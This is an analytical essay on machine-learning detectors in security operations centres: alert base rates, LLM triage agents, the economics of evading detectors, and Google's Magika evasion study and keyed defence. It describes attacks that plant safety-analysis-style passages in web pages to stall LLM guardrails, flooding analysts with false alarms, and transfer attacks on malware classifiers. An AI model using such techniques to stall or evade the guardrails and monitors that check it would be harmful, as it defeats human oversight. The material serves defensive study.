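Suppose a SOC records 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious, the same 0.01% that Yang and colleagues found among the alerts in Illinois. Its detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly flags about 1,000 events a day. The SOC has enough analysts for 500 reviews a day, and they pick alerts at random.

| | Alerts per day | Real attacks among them | Attacks found in 500 reviews |
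|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, events picked at random | – | – | 0.05 |
| Detection rate of 99% | 1,099 | 99 | 45 |
| Evasion cuts the detection rate to 20% | 1,020 | 20 | 10 |

With the detector working normally, 9% of the alerts are real, so 500 reviews find 45 attacks. Without it, analysts picking events at random would find one attack every 20 days. Even after attackers have learned to evade the detector four times out of five, analysts using it still find about 200 times as many attacks as they would without it. Carlini or Willison would rightly call a detector with a 20% detection rate broken as a security boundary, but it would still help these analysts a lot.

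The table's main weakness is that it counts every attack equally. ForAllSecure's *Why I'm Not Sold on Machine Learning in Autonomous Security*, a post on a software-testing company's blog, distinguishes attacks from intrusions. Scanning a network to see which ports respond does not compromise anything, and amateurs trying default passwords will probably fail, but a targeted exploit is likely to work. If the 80 attacks that evade the detector are the targeted ones, the 10 that analysts find may be attacks that would have failed anyway.

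But some crude attacks succeed. Yang and colleagues describe an intruder who tried several ports on several of the Illinois servers without success, then found a misconfigured database and was downloading files to the server two minutes later. A detector tuned to ordinary attacks would be useful against such an intruder. A count of attacks caught still seems to overstate the benefit, but by how much depends on how often crude attacks get through the organisation's other defences.

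### Events that nobody reviews

Analysts cannot correct a mistake on an event they never see. In the example, the 80 evading attacks are among roughly 999,000 events that the detector scored as harmless. Suppose the SOC uses 50 of its 500 reviews to audit a random sample of these events. The chance of picking any given evading attack is 50 in 999,000, or about 1 in 20,000. With 80 such attacks a day, analysts would find one about every 250 days. If they used the same 50 reviews on alerts instead, they would find about one attack a day, even with the detector at its worst. A longer intrusion leaves more events for the audit to sample, but even an attack that left 100 events would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of discovery.

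A SOC therefore needs another way to notice attacks, such as a second kind of sensor or a user who reports something odd. Eleven attacks succeeded in Illinois during the years covered by Yang and colleagues' alerts, and four of them were undetectable from the network alerts, however well those alerts were sorted.

### Alert fatigue and benign triggers

The calculation also assumes that the five-hundredth review of the day is as careful as the first, which Axelsson doubted. He knew of no experiments on intrusion detection, but research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false; in the worked example, 91% are.

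The breach of the American retailer Target in 2013 is the usual example. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, write that Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector months earlier. It detected the attackers' malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the company's SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The product could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say switching it off is common, because so many alarms are false that most SOCs don't want software to act on them and disrupt the business.

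They surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 18 agreed that automated systems alone cannot handle detection and early analysis. One lead analyst said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Other interviewees explained that most of these are what one called benign triggers, in which the rule matches what it should but the activity is legitimate. One customer's sales kept setting off an alarm for database attacks because it sold a piece of furniture with "drop table" in its name, which is also a command to delete part of a database. Yang and colleagues later put benign triggers at 49% of the Illinois alerts.

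These samples are small, and only two of the 20 survey respondents said they used machine-learning tools, so the complaints are mostly about hand-written rules. But benign triggers also cause problems for learned detectors. Training a model on more malware won't teach it that a particular company sells tables. Analysts dismiss such alerts because they know the network and the business, and a detector needs access to that knowledge to dismiss them too.

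Sommer and Paxson had already tried to explain why anomaly detection, which learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it, was heavily researched but very little used in practice. They argued that machine learning works best at recognising things similar to its examples, while an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks unlike anything in its training data. Network traffic also varies so much that most unusual events are harmless. Errors matter more than in product recommendation, because a shopper can ignore a poor suggestion but an analyst has to investigate a false alarm. The detector flags an event only as unusual, so the analyst still has to work out what it means. Ranking events by how unusual they are may therefore save analysts much less time than the detector's benchmark accuracy would suggest.

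### Ranking, closing and blocking

A SOC can act on a detector's score in several ways, and what an evasion costs depends on which it chooses.

If the SOC uses a detector only to rank alerts, an attacker who lowers an alert's score pushes it down the queue, where an analyst may still reach it on a quiet day or return to it after finding another clue. This is the most forgiving use of a detector, but analysts can't always review every alert. With 1,099 alerts and 500 reviews in a day, more than half of the queue gets no attention that day. If this happens every day, a low rank has nearly the same effect as closing the alert. Scores can also route work between programs. Gmail uses a learned model to decide which scanner should examine a file.

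Automatic closing removes an alert from the queue without a person looking at it, so analysts never see an attack that evades the software. But it saves much more time. Suppose that software in the worked example could close 900 of the 1,000 false alarms without closing any real ones. The analysts would have time to review all 199 remaining alerts and find all 99 attacks instead of 45. Even if the software also wrongly closed 40% of the real attacks, they would still find about 59. However, an attacker who learned which alerts the software closes could try to make every attack produce one of those alerts.

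With automatic blocking, an attack that evades the detector goes ahead as it would with no detector. Successful blocks take no analyst time, so the software would stop 99 attacks a day at full strength and 20 under evasion, about twice what the analysts can find. The main drawback is false positives. Blocking would interrupt about 1,000 legitimate events a day, possibly including every sale of a drop table. Since 2020, the Illinois SOC has used a router that handles some of its alerts automatically, for example by blocking the network addresses involved. Blocking addresses seems a sensible place to start, since a wrongly blocked address is easy to unblock. Blocking becomes riskier if the organisation trusts the detector enough to relax other controls, because the detector then serves as a security boundary.

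### Language models as triage analysts

A language model can search logs for some of the local context that older detectors lack, such as what else a user did that day, and then explain its verdict in words. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested four models on alerts from two public datasets of network traffic. The best, GPT-5, recognised nearly all of the false alarms and most of the real attacks, while the weaker models did consistently worse. But each test included a recording of the relevant traffic, so the models did not have to decide where in a company's logs to look.

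Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, made the model find the evidence. They replayed four days of recorded company logs, including an attack in several stages. They then gave GPT-4.1 a sample of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack, one at a time, with tools to search the surrounding logs. They tried five common ways of organising the model's reasoning. The simplest, which made at most three searches before giving a verdict, did best but still closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst closed 70.2%.

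The transcripts suggest some reasons. When its searches returned no records, the model tended to treat the alert as harmless, although an empty result may only mean that it searched for the wrong thing. Four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of attack alerts in that situation. An attacker who leaves few traces, or deletes them, would presumably benefit from this. Asking the model to review its own work also introduced more errors than it fixed in two approaches. The review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong in one approach, and corrected 25 but changed 132 in the other.

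Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that splits the work among three agents. The first investigates and proposes a verdict, the second challenges the verdict without seeing the first's private reasoning, and the third decides or asks for more evidence. The system closes an alert only when it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or when the investigation was complete enough to justify closing it. With the same underlying model, this system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

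This is a large improvement, but there are good reasons not to expect the same figures in a working SOC. The researchers designed the system around failures they had observed on the same alerts. Two rules for repeated web errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so someone who knew this in advance could have matched the system's results by escalating every alert from those rules. Attacks also made up 18% of the sample, a far higher share than in Illinois. By the published figures, the system wrongly escalated about 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, the Illinois SOC would get roughly 280 to 1,600 false escalations a day. The test also didn't include anyone trying to fool the model.

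The wider literature has similar gaps. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu and Ozawa, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies from 2015 onwards and found persistent weaknesses in testing under real working conditions, testing against adversaries and showing that results carry over from one network to another. For now, many analysts use language models more modestly. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI assistant deployed in a working SOC, cites an analysis of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts made over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help interpreting technical data and wording reports, and made the decisions themselves. The paper also cites a test with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries written without human help often left out critical details or got facts wrong.

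### Attacks on the sorting itself

An attacker who can't evade a detector may still be able to flood analysts with false alarms. In the worked example, triggering about 4,000 extra false alarms a day would leave the detection rate at 99% but cut the number of attacks that analysts find from 45 to about 10. Evading the detector four times out of five would help the attacker about as much, but flooding requires knowing only what triggers the detector, which is usually easier to learn than what it misses.

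Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during a building's normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. He also expected attacks on intrusion detectors to increase as more organisations installed them.

Grouping related alerts is a partial defence against being overwhelmed by false alarms. The intruder who got in through the database in Illinois tried to log in to other machines from the server, which produced 1,069 alerts of one type from one address. An analyst can handle those as a single incident, and they make the compromised server easier to notice. To overwhelm a SOC that groups its alerts, an attacker has to vary the false alarms and send them from many places. That takes more work, but a criminal who controls a large network of infected computers could do it.

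Attackers may also be able to exploit language models that reason before they answer, by making them reason for a very long time. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in guardrails, which are models that check each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. They used an automated search to write passages that resemble a safety analysis, and placed them in material the agent would read, such as a web page. The guardrail treated the passage as part of its task and kept analysing. Passages tuned on one small open model also made eight other models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, generate 13 to 63 times as much text per check as usual. Six earlier methods of slowing down language models, most of which try to distract the model with unrelated work, produced at most 1.2 times the usual amount.

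In four complete agent systems, the longest delays ranged from 18 to 148 times the normal response time. Where several agents shared one guardrail, a single poisoned document also delayed agents that had not read it, because their checks waited in the same queue. Filters in front of the guardrail missed the poisoned passages, which read like ordinary prose. Some more capable models got stuck for longer because they followed the planted structure more faithfully.

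An operator can set a time limit on the guardrail's reasoning, but then has to choose what happens when time runs out. If the agent proceeds, the attacker has bypassed the check, and if it stops, the attacker has shut down the service. A SOC that uses a language model for triage can also send the unfinished alert to a person. This works well for an occasional stalled alert, but if an attacker can produce thousands of them, analysts will again have more alerts than they can review.

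Zhou and colleagues did not test triage systems, but these probably have a similar weakness because they also read text that attackers can influence, such as file names and web addresses in logs. Some malware already carries text aimed at AI analysis tools. A sensible precaution would be to give each source of alerts its own limited share of computing time, so that one attacker's material delays only the checks on that material.

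### Over-reliance

Even if nobody attacks the sorting, analysts may come to trust it too much. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. As they handed more work to language models, their main worry shifted from false alarms to attacks that go unnoticed because someone accepted a wrong verdict. They still wanted to adopt the tools, partly because they felt competition left them little choice. The interviews record what practitioners fear but don't measure how often it happens.

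They have good reason to worry, because nearly every event is harmless. In the worked example, a detector that misses 80% of attacks is still right more than 99.99% of the time when it labels an event harmless. Analysts who spot-check a few hundred of these labels will almost certainly find no mistakes, so they learn to trust the detector whether or not it is reliable.

Defenders of triage can reply that without it, exhausted analysts facing thousands of alerts also miss attacks, as the staff at Target did. This seems right, but it justifies letting detectors rank alerts more easily than letting them close alerts, because an analyst who trusts a ranking too much still examines some of them.

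A more ambitious reply is to give the software more autonomy as it proves reliable. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) proposes several levels of autonomy and illustrates them with a simulation in which analysts came to step in only when necessary as their trust in an assistant grew. But because attacks are rare, a run of correct verdicts is an unreliable basis for trust, and the evidence comes from the framework's own simulation.

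Others hope that analysts will catch mistakes if the software gives reasons for its verdicts, but the evidence is discouraging. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study of an explainable-AI tool in real use. Analysts seldom consulted the tool, and it did not make them more accurate. People also struggle to explain their own verdicts. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from their own network. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely justify their answers correctly. With only 12 participants, the exact figure means little, but the result suggests that a reviewer's agreement with a model's explanation is a weak check on the verdict.

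A SOC can learn more by planting attacks. If its testers slip 50 disguised but harmless attacks into a day's events and the detector lets 40 through, the SOC knows by the end of the day that it has a problem. A random audit of the same size would almost certainly have missed it. Planted attacks also give analysts a reason to keep looking. The test covers only attacks that the testers thought of, so a SOC that faces skilled attackers needs testers who are about as skilled.

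## The view that robustness pays by raising the attacker's cost

Skilled attackers are scarce, and most have other ways to spend their time. Supporters of the economic view of detectors therefore care less about whether an evasion exists than about what it costs and what the attacker earns from it. On this view, a more robust detector is worth buying if it makes a profitable crime unprofitable, even though a determined expert could still get through.

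### From the work factor to the cheapest evasion

The idea of measuring security by the attacker's cost is older than learned detectors. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) listed eight design principles for secure computers, then discussed two more from physical security. One of these was the work factor, which compares the cost of getting around a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. For example, there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. Someone who types one per second needs at most about five days to try them all, but a computer that tries a million per second needs less than half a second. So a four-letter password might be adequate against someone guessing by hand but not against someone using a program.

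Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the work factor applies only imperfectly to computers. Many mechanisms have no fixed list of keys to try, so the attacker has to find a mistake in the program, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. The work factor of a detector is somewhat easier to measure, because an attacker can find the detector's mistakes by systematic search, and a researcher can run the same search and time it.

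Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out a measure of this kind. They start with the message the attacker would most like to send, such as the spam email with the best sales pitch. A cost function a(x) gives what the attacker loses by sending some other message x instead. In its simplest form, it counts the words that the attacker has to add or disguise. If c(x) = 0 means that detector c passes x, the minimal adversarial cost is

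MAC(c, a) = min a(x), taken over all x with c(x) = 0.

This measure records how much worse the disguised version is for the attacker, which the worst-case detection rate does not. A spam filter that spammers can always get past might still force them to garble their advertisements so badly that few people buy anything.

The attacker also has to find a message that passes the detector and serves the attacker's purpose well. Lowd and Meek assume that the attacker starts with one message that the detector blocks and one that it passes, and can query the detector with more messages to learn its verdict on each. They call a type of detector learnable by the attacker if the number of queries needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and the size of the detector. Some detectors are not learnable. For example, if a detector passes only two messages out of an enormous number,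 an attacker who knows the worse one can find the better one only by luck or an impossibly long search.

The spam filters of the time were much easier to evade. Many were linear, meaning they added up a weight for each word and compared the total with a threshold. Lowd and Meek proved that working out whether a given word can ever affect such a filter's verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But an attacker can evade the filter without knowing which words matter, using an efficient search, also from Lowd and Meek, that always finds a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

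To test it, they trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. They then ran the search 1,000 times for each filter with several lists of words to choose from. Four of the results were:

| Filter | Words available to the attacker | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common ones | 34 | 25,000 |
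| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common ones | 12 | 10,000 |

With the shorter list, the attacker needed about a tenth as many queries but had to change more words, so an attacker can trade the quality of an evasion against the number of queries. More than half of the searches ended within 17% of the minimum cost, and none ended more than 50% above it. The medians exclude the runs in which the search could not start, which were 16% of those against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer would usually succeed by starting with a different pair of messages, and that a spammer who knew the field could use far fewer queries.

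A program can easily send ten thousand test messages, but a mail provider might notice them. Lowd and Meek left open how well such a search would work against a frequently retrained filter, and asked whether "the knowledge to defeat a classifier today" would be "of any use tomorrow".

### Attacks that have to pay on average

Lowd and Meek measured what an evasion costs the attacker, but not whether the attacker would profit from it. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has studied that question for years. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), he objects to the rule that a secure system has to stop every possible attack. If the rule held for everybody, taking only some precautions would be no better than taking none. Yet most people ignore most security advice and aren't hacked every day. He points out that even if the world had two million cybercriminals, each would have a thousand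 internet users to attend to.

Herley's alternative applies to criminals who want money. Their average gain has to exceed their average cost across all attacks, including failed ones, and that cost includes finding victims and turning access into cash. Turning access into cash is often the hardest step. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password also needs someone to accept the money and send it on in a way the bank can't reverse. Herley cites an estimate that a network of infected computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its operators only $2.7 million.

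He also separates attacks by how their cost grows. In a scalable attack, such as bulk spam, reaching twice as many people costs only slightly more. In a non-scalable attack, the cost rises in proportion to the number of victims, for instance because someone has to research each one. Most people only ever face scalable attacks.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, had already written down the condition for a mass attack to pay. If s is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud, pᵢ the chance that user i falls for the attack, Gᵢ the gain from that user and C(N) the cost of attacking N users, the attacker needs

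(1 − s)(p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) > C(N).

They illustrate it with a woman who uses her dog's name as the password for a bank account holding $100. Suppose that 1% of customers use such a password, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into about one account per million customers investigated. An attack this simple will also attract rivals, who will get into the same accounts. If 100 attackers share the $100, each earns a dollar for investigating a million people.

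When a criminal attacks many people at once, users with weak passwords can escape harm because most other people have stronger ones and the criminal can't easily tell them apart. An attacker who wants one particular person instead looks for the method with the best chance of success against that person for the money and effort it takes, and any single weakness may be enough. Much of the disagreement between the economists and people like Carlini comes from imagining these two different attackers.

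Criminals also compare an attack with the alternatives. Researchers found a way to make shop terminals in Europe accept a stolen payment card without its PIN. Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for criminals to use it, because cards issued in the United States worked in the same shops, were worth as much and had no PIN. The PIN therefore protected European cardholders even though it could be bypassed, but it presumably did not help American cardholders.

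### A break-even model for evasion

The same reasoning gives a simple model of when it pays to evade a detector. Suppose an evasion costs F to develop and c for each target, and that it works on a target with probability p and then yields V. The attacker makes a profit from N targets when

N(pV − c) > F.

If p = 0.5, V = $2 and c = $0.10, figures chosen only for illustration, each target nets the attacker 90 cents on average before development costs. An evasion that costs $10,000 to develop pays for itself after about 11,100 targets, and one that costs $50,000 after about 55,600.

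An evasion also works for only a limited time, because the defender will eventually notice it and retrain the detector. The next table shows the attacker's profit or loss by the number of targets attacked before the retraining.

| Development cost | Evasion ends after 10,000 targets | After 20,000 | After 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | −$1,000 | $8,000 | $44,000 |
| $50,000 | −$41,000 | −$32,000 | $4,000 |

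If the defender retrains after 20,000 targets, the cheap evasion makes money but the expensive one loses it, so making the detector harder to evade is enough to make the attack unprofitable. If the defender retrains after 10,000 targets instead, even the cheap evasion loses money. If retraining takes until 60,000 targets, both evasions make money. In this model, halving the number of targets an evasion reaches has the same effect on whether the attacker breaks even as doubling the evasion's development cost. A company that can't build a much more robust detector may still be able to watch for evasions and respond faster, as Cylance did.

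This view assumes that retraining ends the evasion. If the attacker can repair it for $1,000, the defender has stopped only one evasion, and the next costs very little. Retraining can also make the detector flag more harmless files. Evans (2017), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes a program that kept modifying malicious PDF files until a detector passed them, and ran each version in a sandbox to check that it was still malicious. It found evasive versions of all 500 starting files against Hidost, a detector that had been 99.96% accurate in ordinary tests. When Evans's team retrained Hidost on the evasive files, its false positive rate rose from roughly zero to 30% on one collection of harmless PDFs and 78% on another. A second round of retraining raised these rates to 53% and 85%, far too high for a mail provider to use the detector.

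Unlike F, the cost and gain per target determine whether the attacker can profit at any volume. If c rises above $1 in the example, the attacker loses money on every target. Herley notes that any cost proportional to the number of victims stops an attack from being scalable, and mentions an old proposal to charge a small sum for each email. Gains are often smaller than the $2 in the example. Herley cites a market in which criminals paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers in rich countries, or at most 18 cents each. At that price, an evasion that works half the time would return 9 cents per target, less than the 10 cents it costs. A spammer who pays only a tenth of a cent per message would still make money, but would need to reach about 112,000 people to recover $10,000.

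Account bans also add a cost to each failure. Suppose a service blocks 99% of harmful attempts and closes an account after five blocked ones. If attempts are independent, as in the retry formula given earlier, an attacker makes 99 blocked attempts on average before one gets through, which uses up about 20 accounts. At 99.9% blocking, the attacker would need about 200. Whether this deters anyone depends on the price of an account. Twenty accounts cost $2 at 10 cents each, but $400 if each requires a phone number and a payment card together worth $20 to a criminal.

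Bans would seriously hinder the kind of search that Lowd and Meek studied, unless the attacker can search on a substitute model. If the provider blocked half of the 10,000 test messages in the cheapest case above, the spammer would lose 1,000 accounts under a five-strike rule. But honest customers can also be banned. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 5,000 harmless messages will collect five strikes on average, so a provider would have to let old strikes expire.

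### Gmail's file-type model

Google had the chance to try this approach on Gmail, which has an enormous number of users. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked part of Gmail's malware scanning and then helped to repair it. Nasr and Carlini worked on both this study and *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared in the same month, but this one had a more practical goal.

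Gmail handles too many attachments to run its most advanced malware scanners on every one. A fast check first looks for the signatures of known malware. If it finds none, other software identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as PDFs or Windows programs. Magika, a neural network, does part of this sorting. It identifies a file's type from just 1,536 bytes, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Google had reported that Magika identified file types better than its older rule-based tools and allowed 11% more files to go to specialised document scanners.

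Magika doesn't look for malware, and its developers had said that they had not designed it to withstand attack. But if it mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the PDF scanner may never examine the file. Magika had therefore become part of the trusted computing base for the file types where Gmail depended on it.

Google had also released Magika to the public, with the same parameters that Gmail was using, so the researchers had white-box access. They began with 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika recognised, and did not check whether the altered files would still open. Changing five bytes fooled Magika about 90% of the time. They then changed only bytes that they could alter without breaking the file, in seven common formats including PDFs, Word documents and Linux programs. They now needed 13 bytes to reach 90% in every format, and with more changes they reached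 100%. Keeping the files valid, the problem-space condition that Pierazzi and colleagues had emphasised, required changing about eight more bytes.

The attack fooled Magika 90% of the time, but fooling all of Gmail was harder. With Google's permission, the researchers emailed a malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. They had chosen a file that popular antivirus products did not recognise, and they also had to avoid other rules that Gmail uses to sort attachments. The file arrived in a form that some computers would not open automatically. The experiment shows that a single small model could let malware through the whole system, but it does not measure how often ordinary criminals would succeed.

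### Defences that fell short

Since anyone could download the public Magika, the obvious fix was to give Gmail a different, private version. Nasr and colleagues tested whether attackers could evade the private version with transfer attacks. They assumed that the attacker knew the defence, had similar training data and could train substitute models, but didn't know the private model's parameters or secrets.

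Retraining Magika from a different random starting point initially made evasion harder. When attackers changed ten bytes using a single substitute model as a guide, they evaded the private model 35% of the time, compared with 90% when they had the model itself. But attackers who trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them regained most of the lost success. Changing the network's architecture had a similar effect, which attackers could overcome by training substitutes with varied architectures.

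With secret preprocessing, Gmail's version would read its 1,536 bytes from slightly different places in the file, unknown to the attacker. Attacks developed on a single substitute model then transferred considerably less often. An attacker who trained thousands of substitutes, each reading from different places, still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker could narrow down the secret, and so train fewer models, by sending test files to the target and watching how it classified them.

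The researchers also tried adversarial training, which means training the model against freshly generated attacks. The model then resisted changes up to the size it had trained on, but larger ones succeeded almost every time. Its accuracy on unaltered files also fell, from 99% to 97% when they trained it against ten changed bytes and to below 90% with fifteen. For a service of Gmail's size, even a small loss of accuracy affects millions of people.

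Gradient unpairing instead changes the public model. The defender retrains it so that the input changes that most affect its output differ from those that most affect the private model's. An evasion that works on the public model should then fail on the private one. The retraining barely reduced the public model's accuracy, but an attacker who knew about the method could train more models the same way and search for input changes that fooled them all.

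### The keyed defence

The version that Google deployed applies one round of AES to a file's bytes before passing them to Gmail's private model. AES is a standard cipher that uses a secret key to scramble data in 16-byte blocks, normally over ten or more rounds. If an attacker changes one byte of the file, several of the bytes that reach the model change in a way that depends on the key.

One round of encryption is far too weak to protect a secret message, but full encryption would destroy the patterns the model needs to recognise a file. Accuracy dropped sharply as the researchers added rounds. With one round, the model remained accurate enough to use, and the extra step took less than a millionth of a second per file.

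They then took the role of a well-equipped attacker, training 512 substitute models, each with a different key, and looking for changes that fooled all of them. With 50 changed bytes, this attack succeeded only 20% of the time. The secret reading positions had failed partly because an attacker could cover the plausible choices, whereas an AES key has at least 2¹²⁸ possible values.

The improvement from 13 bytes and 90% to 50 bytes and 20% is somewhat misleading because the earlier attacker had Gmail's actual parameters and the later one had only substitutes. Part of the improvement therefore comes simply from making the model private. A fairer comparison is with the other private versions, which attackers with enough substitutes could beat most of the time. The key still helped a lot compared with those versions.

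It also gives the detector something closer to the replaceable secret that Kerckhoffs's principle calls for. But the comparison with a cipher is loose, because the model has learned to read bytes scrambled with one particular key, so replacing the key means training a new model. The evidence that attackers can't get around the key is also much weaker than the evidence for AES, which has withstood decades of public attempts to break it, whereas here one team with 512 substitutes mostly failed.

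### No longer the weakest component

Nasr and colleagues wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's defences. They did not try to make it impossible to fool, which they say researchers have failed to do for any such model in more than a decade.

It is sensible to stop raising the cost of an attack once it matches the cost of the cheapest alternative, because an attacker will take the cheapest route. Suppose that getting Gmail to misroute a file costs $1,000 and evading the PDF scanner directly costs $10,000. Raising the cost of misrouting to $10,000 makes the attack ten times as expensive. Raising it further to $100,000 adds nothing, since the attacker will evade the scanner instead. If a link to a malicious website works just as well and costs $100, neither improvement makes much difference.

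Nasr and colleagues call fooling the specialised scanners a significantly harder task, which may well be true, but they didn't measure how hard it is. Older evidence is less reassuring. In 2017, Evans reported that 179 of 380 malicious PDFs got past Gmail's classifier after his team made one simple change to them. Gmail has presumably changed a great deal since then, so someone would need to repeat that sort of test on the current scanners to find out whether Magika is still the weakest component.

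Evans's results also suggest that one detector can take much more effort to evade than another that looks equally good. Of 500 files his program altered to evade Hidost, 387 also evaded another detector, PDFrate, but of 500 it altered to evade PDFrate, only 2 also evaded Hidost. Both detectors were more than 99% accurate on ordinary files, so a buyer couldn't have predicted this difference from their test scores.

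### Openness and secrecy

Publishing Magika made the attack much easier, but Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design supports publication. The principle is much the same as Kerckhoffs's, but they add that many people can review an open design and that doubtful customers can check it for themselves. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a widely distributed system to stay secret.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" records a dissenting view in a footnote, one especially common among people used to military security. They hold that a mechanism should be strong enough to survive publication, but that its owners should still keep it secret, because secrecy may significantly raise "the price of penetration, especially the risk of detection". The argument is economic, since an attacker who doesn't know the design has to experiment on the real system, where somebody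 may notice.

Nasr and colleagues mostly favour openness. They accept that releasing Magika may have helped attackers, but the release also let researchers study a real system, find the weakness and test repairs. They published the code for the keyed defence and withheld the attack code, which universities can request. They conclude that if the private model has a defence like theirs, an attacker gains no advantage from having the public model. Google can then publish the design and a working model while keeping Gmail's key and parameters secret.

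That seems a better arrangement than either extreme, although one case can't show how much openness helps. Nobody can rule out that a criminal found the weakness first, and the researchers had help from Google that an outsider would not get. Still, Cylance's scanner was proprietary, and that secrecy didn't stop Skylight Cyber from finding a way around it. The attacks on MELON described earlier also suggest that the benefit of secrecy is real but limited.

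### Where the cost argument is weak

The Gmail study measures the attacker's effort mainly by the number of bytes changed, which Nasr and colleagues concede is a poor measure. An attacker's computer can change 50 bytes about as easily as 13. More changes to a picture make an attack more visible to people, but nobody looks at the bytes of a PDF, and the file is just as malicious with 1,000 altered bytes as with ten. Nasr and colleagues found that in most common formats an attacker can freely alter more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes.

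The fall in the success rate matters more, but how much more depends on whether the attacker can test files in advance. In the break-even model with V = $2 and c = $0.10, cutting p from 0.9 to 0.2 raises the number of targets needed to recover $10,000 from about 5,900 to about 33,300. That assumes the attacker sends each target a file without knowing whether it will get through. But anyone can open a Gmail account and test files by sending them to it. If one altered file in five gets through, an attacker could test about five and send the one that works to every target. The defence would then add a few tests to the development cost and leave p close to 0.9.

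Gmail could make such testing harder by watching for accounts that receive a suspicious series of attachments, or by rescanning files after delivery. The keyed defence, which Nasr and colleagues designed against transfer attacks, doesn't address the problem by itself, as they acknowledge. An attacker who can make many queries to the real system could still succeed, as could one who stole the model and the key. Enough random changes also fool the model.

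Another problem is that many criminals can use an evasion that only one of them paid to develop. If ten gangs split the cost of a $50,000 evasion equally, each pays $5,000 and breaks even after about 5,600 targets. This helps them less if the defender responds after a fixed total number of attacks, since together they still need about 55,600 targets to break even. But if the defender retrains once a month, ten gangs can reach about ten times as many people as one gang before each update. When someone publishes the evasion for free, F is zero for everyone who copies it. Herley suspects that specialists who sell tools and services to other criminals already keep much of the profit from cybercrime.

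The competition between attackers that Florêncio and Herley describe partly offsets this. If all ten gangs attack the same people, they have to share whatever those people have. Sharing hurts gangs that empty bank accounts more than gangs that send spam, because many advertisers can use the same inbox.

Herley limits his analysis to attackers who seek a profit, but some don't. If a government values access to a particular diplomat's email at $1 million, it could rationally spend nearly $500,000 on an evasion that it uses once and that has a 50% chance of success. Ordinary criminals may put similar effort into attacking a bank or an unusually wealthy person. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), argues that attackers who work on victims one at a time need people who are worth far more than average and whose value is easy to see. Such targets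 get little protection from the average attack being unprofitable.

*The Attacker Moves Second* sets a stricter standard than the Gmail study, counting a defence as easy to break if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. The two standards suit different purposes. If a day of computing costs $2,000, an attacker in the example needs only about 2,200 targets to recover the money, so the cost would rarely deter someone who sends malware to the whole internet. It might deter someone who wants to cheat one small company out of $500. Neither case would justify calling the detector a security boundary, and the Gmail study doesn't call it one.

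### Which measures of cost would be convincing

A useful measure would start from the attacker's total cost. A company could hire a skilled outside team, pay it only if it gets harmless test files through the complete system, and record the hours, computing, accounts and queries that each success takes. Doing this before and after adding a new defence would show how much the defence adds to the attacker's cost. Nasr and colleagues make a start by reporting how many substitute models their attackers trained, but they don't convert these numbers into money or compare them with the cost of the cheapest direct attack.

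The same team should then try again after the defender has retrained. The cost of the second evasion as a fraction of the first would answer Lowd and Meek's question about whether what an attacker learned earlier still helps later. If the first evasion costs $50,000 and each later one costs $500, the initial cost will deter only newcomers. The company would also need to know how many targets an evasion reaches before anyone notices it, which it could estimate from past incidents. It would need to update these measurements regularly, since AI tools may be making evasions cheaper to develop.

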